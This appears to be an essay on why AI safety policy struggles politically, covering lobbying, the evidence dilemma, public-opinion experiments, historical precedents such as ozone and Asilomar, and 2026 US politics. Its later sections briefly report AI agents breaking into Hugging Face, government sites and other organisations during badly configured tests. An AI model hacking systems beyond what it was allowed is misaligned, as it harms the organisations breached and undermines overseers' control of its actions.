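Even if most voters want a policy, a few organised opponents can often stop it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and give 330 million Americans a benefit worth $10 each. The total benefit is $3.3 billion, more than three times the $1 billion cost. But each company has good reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to defend $10. If the benefit comes in 20 years, some of the people who would gain are too young to vote now.

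AI companies are spending millions of dollars on lobbying. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though it lobbies on many other subjects.

Campaign money is larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. The fund said it wanted one national law instead of many state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Targeting him could discourage politicians elsewhere from proposing similar bills. Meta set up its own funds for state elections, and the *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company was prepared to spend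 $65 million.

But the industry is not united. In the same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would suit it. Money from a friendly company helps to balance the spending, but it also lets opponents present a safety law as that company's business strategy.

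Industry lobbying doesn't always succeed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although parts of the industry had lobbied for the ban. Companies usually have more success on technical questions that get little public attention, such as how to define a reportable incident. Companies that want no new law also have an easier task than their opponents, because they only have to delay it.

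### The evidence dilemma

Some officials would resist the lobbyists if they were sure the danger was real. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and about 100 other experts call their difficulty an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their rules may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, because AI can improve in sudden leaps. Bengio and his colleagues mention if-then commitments as one partial solution, and requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release it as another.

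The argument since then has been about how much evidence a law needs. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should rest on scientific understanding instead of hype. They also want governments to help produce evidence instead of just waiting for scientists, with laws that, for example, make companies disclose more and protect outside researchers who test models.

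Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are suspicious of the phrase "evidence-based". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s also called for more research, which delayed regulation for years. They add that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks, because researchers study harms that are easy to measure and AI companies control much of the information about the others. A government that demands strong evidence will therefore tend to neglect unfamiliar dangers.

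The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest, since Casper and his colleagues also think regulation should first aim to find and study the risks. The papers differ mainly in emphasis. Casper and his colleagues have the better argument about what to do meanwhile, because the right standard of proof depends on how burdensome the measure is. As in the example of the five-year delay, a measure that imposes only a light burden can be worth having even when the danger is unlikely. Waiting until the danger is 95% certain makes sense only if the rule would be nearly as bad as the disaster.

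Bommasani and his colleagues' approach still has a political advantage. A legislator who thinks AI risk is exaggerated can vote for a disclosure law to prove it. But such a law has to require the right disclosures. California's definition of a critical safety incident didn't cover the Hugging Face hack, so the state did not receive a report that might have persuaded a sceptic.

### What do people do when they hear about AI risk?

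Some researchers who study bias and surveillance worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Nature* made this argument in a June 2023 editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, and others read about its present harms or its benefits.

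The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. This is good evidence that ordinary readers can hold both concerns after seeing a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about legislatures and funders, which have limited time and money and may have to choose between the two.

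For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with about 2,400 Americans in March 2024. Some participants read that experts expected human-level AI by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060. The dates had little effect on support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. The study was about jobs, so people might respond differently to a warning about losing control of AI. But the result fits the climate research, and it suggests that campaigners gain little by choosing the most alarming timeline they can defend.

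Neither experiment measured votes, and worry about AI is a poor guide to how people vote. People who fear AI may oppose a particular law because they distrust the agency that would enforce it, and people who support the law may still choose a candidate for their views on inflation. In 2025, hardly anyone mentioned AI when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Even overwhelming support may not be enough. In April 2013, about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks for more gun buyers, but a bill to expand them got only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. Voters who opposed the bill cared more about the issue and were more likely to base their vote on it.

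Legislators can often pass a cheap technical measure that few people have heard of, such as a chip registry, without much public enthusiasm, as long as nobody powerful objects. But a ban on superintelligence would need voters who cared enough to punish politicians for opposing it.

### What does a false alarm cost?

People who warn about AI have been wrong before. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have brought up the episode ever since. In August 2025 Sacks announced that "Doomer narratives were wrong", because no company's AI had rapidly pulled ahead of the rest. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Politicians can cite a failed prediction about speed as proof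 that the danger isn't real, even though it is weak evidence of that.

False alarms about tornadoes can lead to more deaths in later ones. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas that had received many false alarms with tornadoes in areas that had received few. A typical increase in the false alarm rate (one standard deviation) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, presumably because people had learned to ignore the sirens.

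The more confident a forecaster was, the more credibility they should lose for being wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that human-level AI will arrive by a certain year and another gives 10%. If the year passes without it, someone who used to trust them equally should now favour the second by nine to one, because the second gave that outcome a 90% chance and the first gave it 10%. The second forecaster loses almost no credibility for having warned about a real possibility.

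A vague warning avoids this test, but a sceptical minister has good reason to ignore it. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises about AGI are nearly impossible to verify because they lie in an undefined future, and a warning with no date or probability is equally hard to check.

Admitting uncertainty reduces trust less than many people expect. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, in which people read facts with or without a statement of how uncertain those facts were. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a verbal statement that the number might be higher or lower reduced it more.

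People can accept that an unlikely disaster is possible and still not prepare for it. Healy and Malhotra cite research finding that only 20% to 27% of households in high-risk flood areas had flood insurance between 1992 and 1997. Governments sometimes do better than householders, especially when experts can measure the risk and publicly update their estimates. In February 2025 NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%, then lowered the estimate to almost zero within a week after new observations. Few people accused the agency of raising a false alarm, because it had said all along that a miss was much more likely.

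AI forecasters can't measure an orbit as astronomers can, so their probabilities will always be more disputed. They can still say what they would do if they are wrong. Winter and Bullock admit that most of their measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled. This makes their proposal easier to defend as insurance, which people accept can be worth buying even if they never make a claim.

### Promises that voters can believe

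If voters mainly doubt that they will get what they pay for, politicians should try to make the promise more believable. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment when the money went into a trust fund reserved for that purpose. They were also much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, oversaw the project. Jacobs and Matthews also recommend simple policies, because voters are more likely to believe in a plan they can understand.

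For AI, this suggests giving a testing institute a multi-year budget from a fee on large developers, and barring the legislature from spending that money on anything else. New York and Illinois already make large developers pay the cost of administering the states' AI laws. A minister could also explain in one sentence that outsiders test the model before the company releases it, while a long list of compute thresholds and exemptions would be hard to explain so briefly.

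Another approach is to tie the measure to harm that people can already see. DNA screening and safer hospital computers are easy to defend this way, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that the public is most concerned about AI's present harms. The evidence from climate policy is mixed. In a survey of 24 countries published in 2016, Paul Bain and colleagues found that people who expected climate action to bring other benefits, such as new industries or a more caring community, were more willing to act. That same year, Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath reported experiments in which arguments about such benefits did no better than the usual arguments about climate risk.

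A policy justified by a present harm may also end up addressing only that harm. A law against fake videos may do nothing about loss of control over AI, just as American nanotechnology funding kept the name but dropped molecular manufacturing. Linking present and distant threats works best when the same measure helps with both, as a security inspection does.

### Speaking for people who can't vote yet

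The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill think governments give far too little weight to the long-term future. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2020), they propose research offices inside government to study long-term trends, and assemblies of randomly chosen citizens to consider the interests of future generations. Lawmakers would have to publish a "posterity impact assessment" of how a bill would affect those generations. Eventually, one house of the legislature would represent future generations.

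Nobody has tried the last idea, but several countries have created weaker bodies to protect long-term interests.

| Body | Powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations (2001) | Could demand information and ask for time to study bills | Parliament never replaced the first commissioner, whose term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post |
| Hungary's commissioner for future generations (2008) | Could investigate complaints and challenge decisions that harmed the environment | Became a deputy to the general ombudsman in 2012, with weaker powers |
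| Britain's Climate Change Committee (2008) | Recommends limits on emissions, and the government must explain itself if it sets different ones | Parliament adopted the first six limits at the recommended level, but in 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the law behind them |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner (2016) | Advises and reviews public bodies but cannot overrule them | Still exists, and opposed a motorway that the Welsh government cancelled in 2019 |

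Israel's commissioner had enough power to annoy legislators, who soon abolished the post. The Welsh commissioner has less power and has lasted longer, but it is hard to say how much the office has achieved. The first minister cited cost and environmental damage when he cancelled the motorway, and he might have cancelled it without the commissioner's influence. In 2019 a judge also refused to let campaigners use the Welsh law to challenge a school closure.

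Britain's Climate Change Committee is probably the best model for an AI committee. It deals with one subject, publishes advice that ministers have to answer, and can measure their progress against a numerical target. British emissions have fallen to about half their 1990 level, though the decline began before the committee existed and owes a lot to the closure of coal power stations. An AI committee could report every year on what the newest AI systems can do and whether the government's safeguards are keeping up. In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision on the Federal Trade Commission would make it harder to protect such a body from a hostile president.

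Courts can sometimes enforce a duty to the future. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that its climate law was partly unconstitutional because it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. Within months parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut to a 65% cut. The judges could rely on an estimate of how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit. There is no such estimate for AI, so a court would find it much harder to decide that a government had done too little.

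It may also be better to emphasise today's voters than future generations. If human-level AI arrives in 2050, the expert panel's median date, most of today's voters under 40 will still be alive. A politician can more easily persuade them to protect their own old age than to protect people born in 2200, provided they believe the protection will still be there when they need it.

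## What has moved governments to act early?

Governments have sometimes acted against dangers that most of their voters would not have lived to see. They have searched for dangerous asteroids and signed treaties to protect the ozone layer. Scientists have also tried to limit their own research, including the physicist Leo Szilard in the 1930s and biologists at the Asilomar conference in 1975. People remember these cases because somebody acted, so the table also includes a case where governments had plenty of warning and still did too little.

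| Case | How distant was the harm? | What evidence was there? | Who paid? | What triggered action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid survey, 1998 | Probably many thousands of years | Old craters, and a comet that hit Jupiter | American taxpayers, a few million dollars a year | The comet, and pressure from Congress |
| Ozone treaties, 1985 and 1987 | Decades | A theory from 1974, then measured losses over Antarctica | Makers and users of the chemicals | Scientific warnings and American pressure |
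| Asilomar, 1975 | Immediate, if it was real | Very little either way | Biologists, through delays and safer laboratories | One planned experiment |
| Szilard's secrecy, 1934–1940 | About a decade | Theory, then the splitting of uranium in 1938 | Physicists who gave up publishing | Fear of Nazi Germany |
| Pandemic preparedness before 2020 | It could come in any year | Three flu pandemics in a century, and SARS in 2003 | Taxpayers, every year | Outbreaks, but the effort faded after each one |

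### Asteroids and ozone

An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth only about once in 500,000 years. But in July 1994, pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as big as the Earth, which amateurs could see through small telescopes. A House committee asked NASA for a plan, and in 1998 the agency set a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. NASA met the goal a few years late. No industry had a reason to oppose the search, and NASA could easily measure its progress.

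The more expensive work went slowly. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020 but didn't provide enough money, and NASA had found fewer than half by the deadline. In February 2013 an object about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people. NASA's budget for the search doubled from $20 million in 2012 to $40 million in 2014, although it had already grown fivefold between 2009 and 2012. In September 2022, 24 years after the first survey goal, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

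Action on ozone was harder because companies had money at stake. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would slowly destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 about 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cutting CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

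Public alarm about the ozone hole probably helped governments agree on the Montreal Protocol. But scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the hole, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down its influence on the talks. The Vienna Convention probably helped too, because governments were already preparing to negotiate a protocol when the hole was reported. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had accepted the idea of limits in 1986. It could make substitutes, and a treaty, unlike an American law, would bind its foreign competitors. The protocol also let governments tighten the cuts after regular scientific reviews, and in 1990 they agreed to phase CFCs out completely.

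### Scientists who restrained themselves

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he put the experiment off. Three years later he and ten others called for a pause on some kinds of genetic engineering, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them as the work turned out to be safer than people had feared.

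In *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), written for MIRI, Katja Grace examines how similar this episode was to preparations for advanced AI. One big difference is that the possible harm was near, since Berg's bacterium, if dangerous, could have infected someone that year. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that experts will sometimes pause for an uncertain danger, but weak evidence that they will pause for a distant one. The pause was also short and did not cost any company billions of dollars.

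According to AI Impacts, Leo Szilard had foreseen nuclear explosives by 1934, and by 1936 he had persuaded the British military to keep his patent on the chain reaction secret. In early 1939, after German chemists had split the uranium atom, he asked other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. American physicists began to withhold papers in 1940, which kept a useful result about graphite from German scientists. But in the Soviet Union, Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin in 1942.

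Szilard had more success getting a government's attention. He persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project. The government listened to a warning about a weapon that didn't exist yet, and responded by building it. Telling a government how powerful AI could become may carry the same risk, although the war with Germany makes this case unusual. Ord (2022) also warns against treating the history of the atomic bomb as a map, because a new technology could develop quite differently.

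Scientists and companies rarely hold back voluntarily. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI, including Leo Szilard's effort to keep nuclear fission research secret and the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Restraint was more likely when the risk was salient, the field was small, journals and respected scientists supported it, and the government seemed ready to step in. Frontier AI has few developers and a salient risk, but those developers are competing for enormous profits.

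### A warning that didn't work

Respected scientists gave an early warning in all four cases, but such warnings don't always lead governments to act early. Experts warned about pandemics for decades before 2020, with much better evidence than Szilard or Berg had.

Governments reacted to each pandemic scare before COVID-19. In November 2005, when bird flu was spreading, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic, and Congress provided most of it. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, the US government handed out tens of millions of respirator masks from its stockpile, and it never fully replaced them. In 2019 an international index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries. Britain's official inquiry later concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans were for influenza. The World Health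 Organization estimates that COVID-19 directly or indirectly caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea. The government responded by changing the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. It approved its first COVID-19 test in early February 2020, weeks before most countries had enough tests.

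Pandemic preparation also has to continue every year, because masks expire and trained staff leave, whereas a catalogue of asteroids stays useful once astronomers have made it. An AI testing institute is more like pandemic preparation, because tests written for one generation of models are soon useless for the next.

### What makes an event change policy?

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain these bursts of activity in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). A proposal has its best chance when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution ready, and the political mood is favourable. These opportunities are brief. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the "focusing events" that can create them. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and mainly affects one place or group. Officials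 and the public also learn of it at almost the same time.

A disaster can move a government to act on an issue it has long debated. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Birkland found that a disaster leads to less policy change when no organised group is pressing for a particular policy, as was the case with hurricanes at the time.

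If AI follows this pattern, official attention should rise sharply after a visible accident, and any laws that follow should come mostly from proposals written before it.

### From ChatGPT to the retreat of 2025

The first burst of attention followed a product release rather than an accident. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% that December to 52% in August 2023, then stayed at about half for the next two years.

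In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration there.

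ChatGPT made advanced AI seem close, and for a year that was enough to get governments to hold meetings, found institutes and make promises. It wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it hadn't done any obvious harm.

The promises were easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's order as soon as he returned to office. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

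### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 fits Birkland's definition much better than ChatGPT did, because it was sudden and unusual and suggested that worse could happen. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that by October the victims included private companies, research institutions and several government agencies. The Associated Press had reported only that OpenAI's agents "probed" government sites, so Pointer may overstate some of the breaches. In September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

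These AI incidents departed from Birkland's definition because officials and the public learned about them only when a company chose to announce them, whereas an oil spill is visible to everyone. If Hugging Face had kept quiet in July, there might have been no focusing event. Besides informing officials, reporting rules for AI can therefore determine which accidents the public hears about.

The federal government's main response was a voluntary agreement, with no legal penalty for companies that break it. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the hack, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says the accord allowed for future regulation but mostly covered voluntary steps, such as safety assessments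 by internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

Trump had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. He seems to have accepted that AI could be extremely powerful and concluded that the United States should build it first, much as Roosevelt's government did with the atomic bomb.

The public was more cautious. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), written for the polling centre AP-NORC, describes a poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) said too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

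One poll can't show how much of this worry the incidents caused, and Pew's figures suggest that much of it predated them. Neither party was widely trusted to handle AI, with 23% trusting the Democrats more, 21% trusting the Republicans more, and 39% trusting neither.

### What were people voting about?

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor.

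This 56% is hard to interpret because the question combined AI with data centres. A voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of losing control of AI would give the same answer. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes the answers as being about data centres alone. It also reports that voters' top concerns were the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. According to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, a Marquette poll in Wisconsin before the election found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

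Local votes on data centres are easier to interpret, although reports differ on how many restrictions passed. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gave 33 early on the morning after the election, when 11 of the 45 measures on its list were still undecided. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gave 44, and Crowell & Moring gave more than 40.

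The clearest first-hand count of local votes on data centres is from Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them. Nine of these 40 results were purely advisory. In the remaining contest, the small town of Harwood, North Dakota, voted against an extra review of large projects.

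FOX 2's figure of 44 apparently comes from a longer list in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The list sorts every result into "restrict" or "allow", however the question was worded, so the 44 probably includes proposals that voters rejected.

Most of this opposition had little to do with human-level AI. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Ohio residents worried about rising electricity costs, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. The opposition also began before the incidents. In April, before the July attack, about 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure requiring public approval for large tax incentives, according to the Washington Examiner's *Wisconsin town becomes first to restrict data centers as pushback grows nationwide* (2026).

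The new limits won't do much about dangerous AI either. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) says the most common limit was a cap on a site's electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a 25-megawatt site could run more than 16,000 chips, eight times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. A company that wants a bigger site can build it in another town.

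These votes still matter for AI policy because they changed what politicians thought was safe to support. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres, and he lost to a Democrat who wanted a full moratorium. Slow, familiar costs like these probably changed more votes than the hacks did, though they don't fit the definition of a focusing event.

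### The new Congress

Legislators had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Some respond directly to the incidents. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let people hacked by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. Representative Ted Lieu plans one that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Others go as far as the Sanders and Casar ban.

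In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members by December. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions. It would ask its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence what happened, then advise Congress. The caucus could be useful, but it depends on what those contacts will tell it.

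The first bill to make progress after the election dealt with electricity. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would change federal permitting and protect consumers from the costs of powering data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. The White House's March proposals also covered electricity costs, along with child safety, copyright, censorship and education. Democrats could probably reach a deal on several of these issues, but even a deal that covered them all could leave out loss of control.

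Any law on frontier models will struggle to get enough votes. The Democrats need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans if everyone votes. The September poll makes some Republican support plausible.

Democrats also disagree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose it because it would take work away from them. AP reports that by 4 December there was no clear consensus on which core ideas should become law, or on whether a federal law should override state laws.

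Outside groups want to keep pressing governments to act. In early December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement persuaded the US House to pass a freeze resolution in 1983 but did not achieve a freeze.

### Was the doubt of 2013 justified?

Hallquist was largely right that the public wouldn't put much effort into a distant problem. Support grew when AI seemed close and people could see harm, and much of it came from worries about bills and jobs. By early December 2026, the incidents still had not led to a federal safety law.

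He was less right about legislators. California and New York passed their frontier AI laws before the Hugging Face hack, so legislators there didn't need a focusing event. The FRONTIER Act began as a draft written before the hack, and that draft already included incident reports and audits. The chip bills that may become law with the defence bill also predate the Nvidia scandal, which gave them momentum in November.

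Kingdon and Birkland would have expected this. When a shock arrives, legislators mostly use something already written. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that the new state laws are one reason she is more optimistic about federal regulation than she was a year ago.

Later laws can also repeat mistakes from early drafts, such as the narrow definition of a critical safety incident that New York and Illinois adopted from California. The hack exposed that mistake while Trahan's bill was still before Congress, so she has had the chance to correct it in her rewrite.
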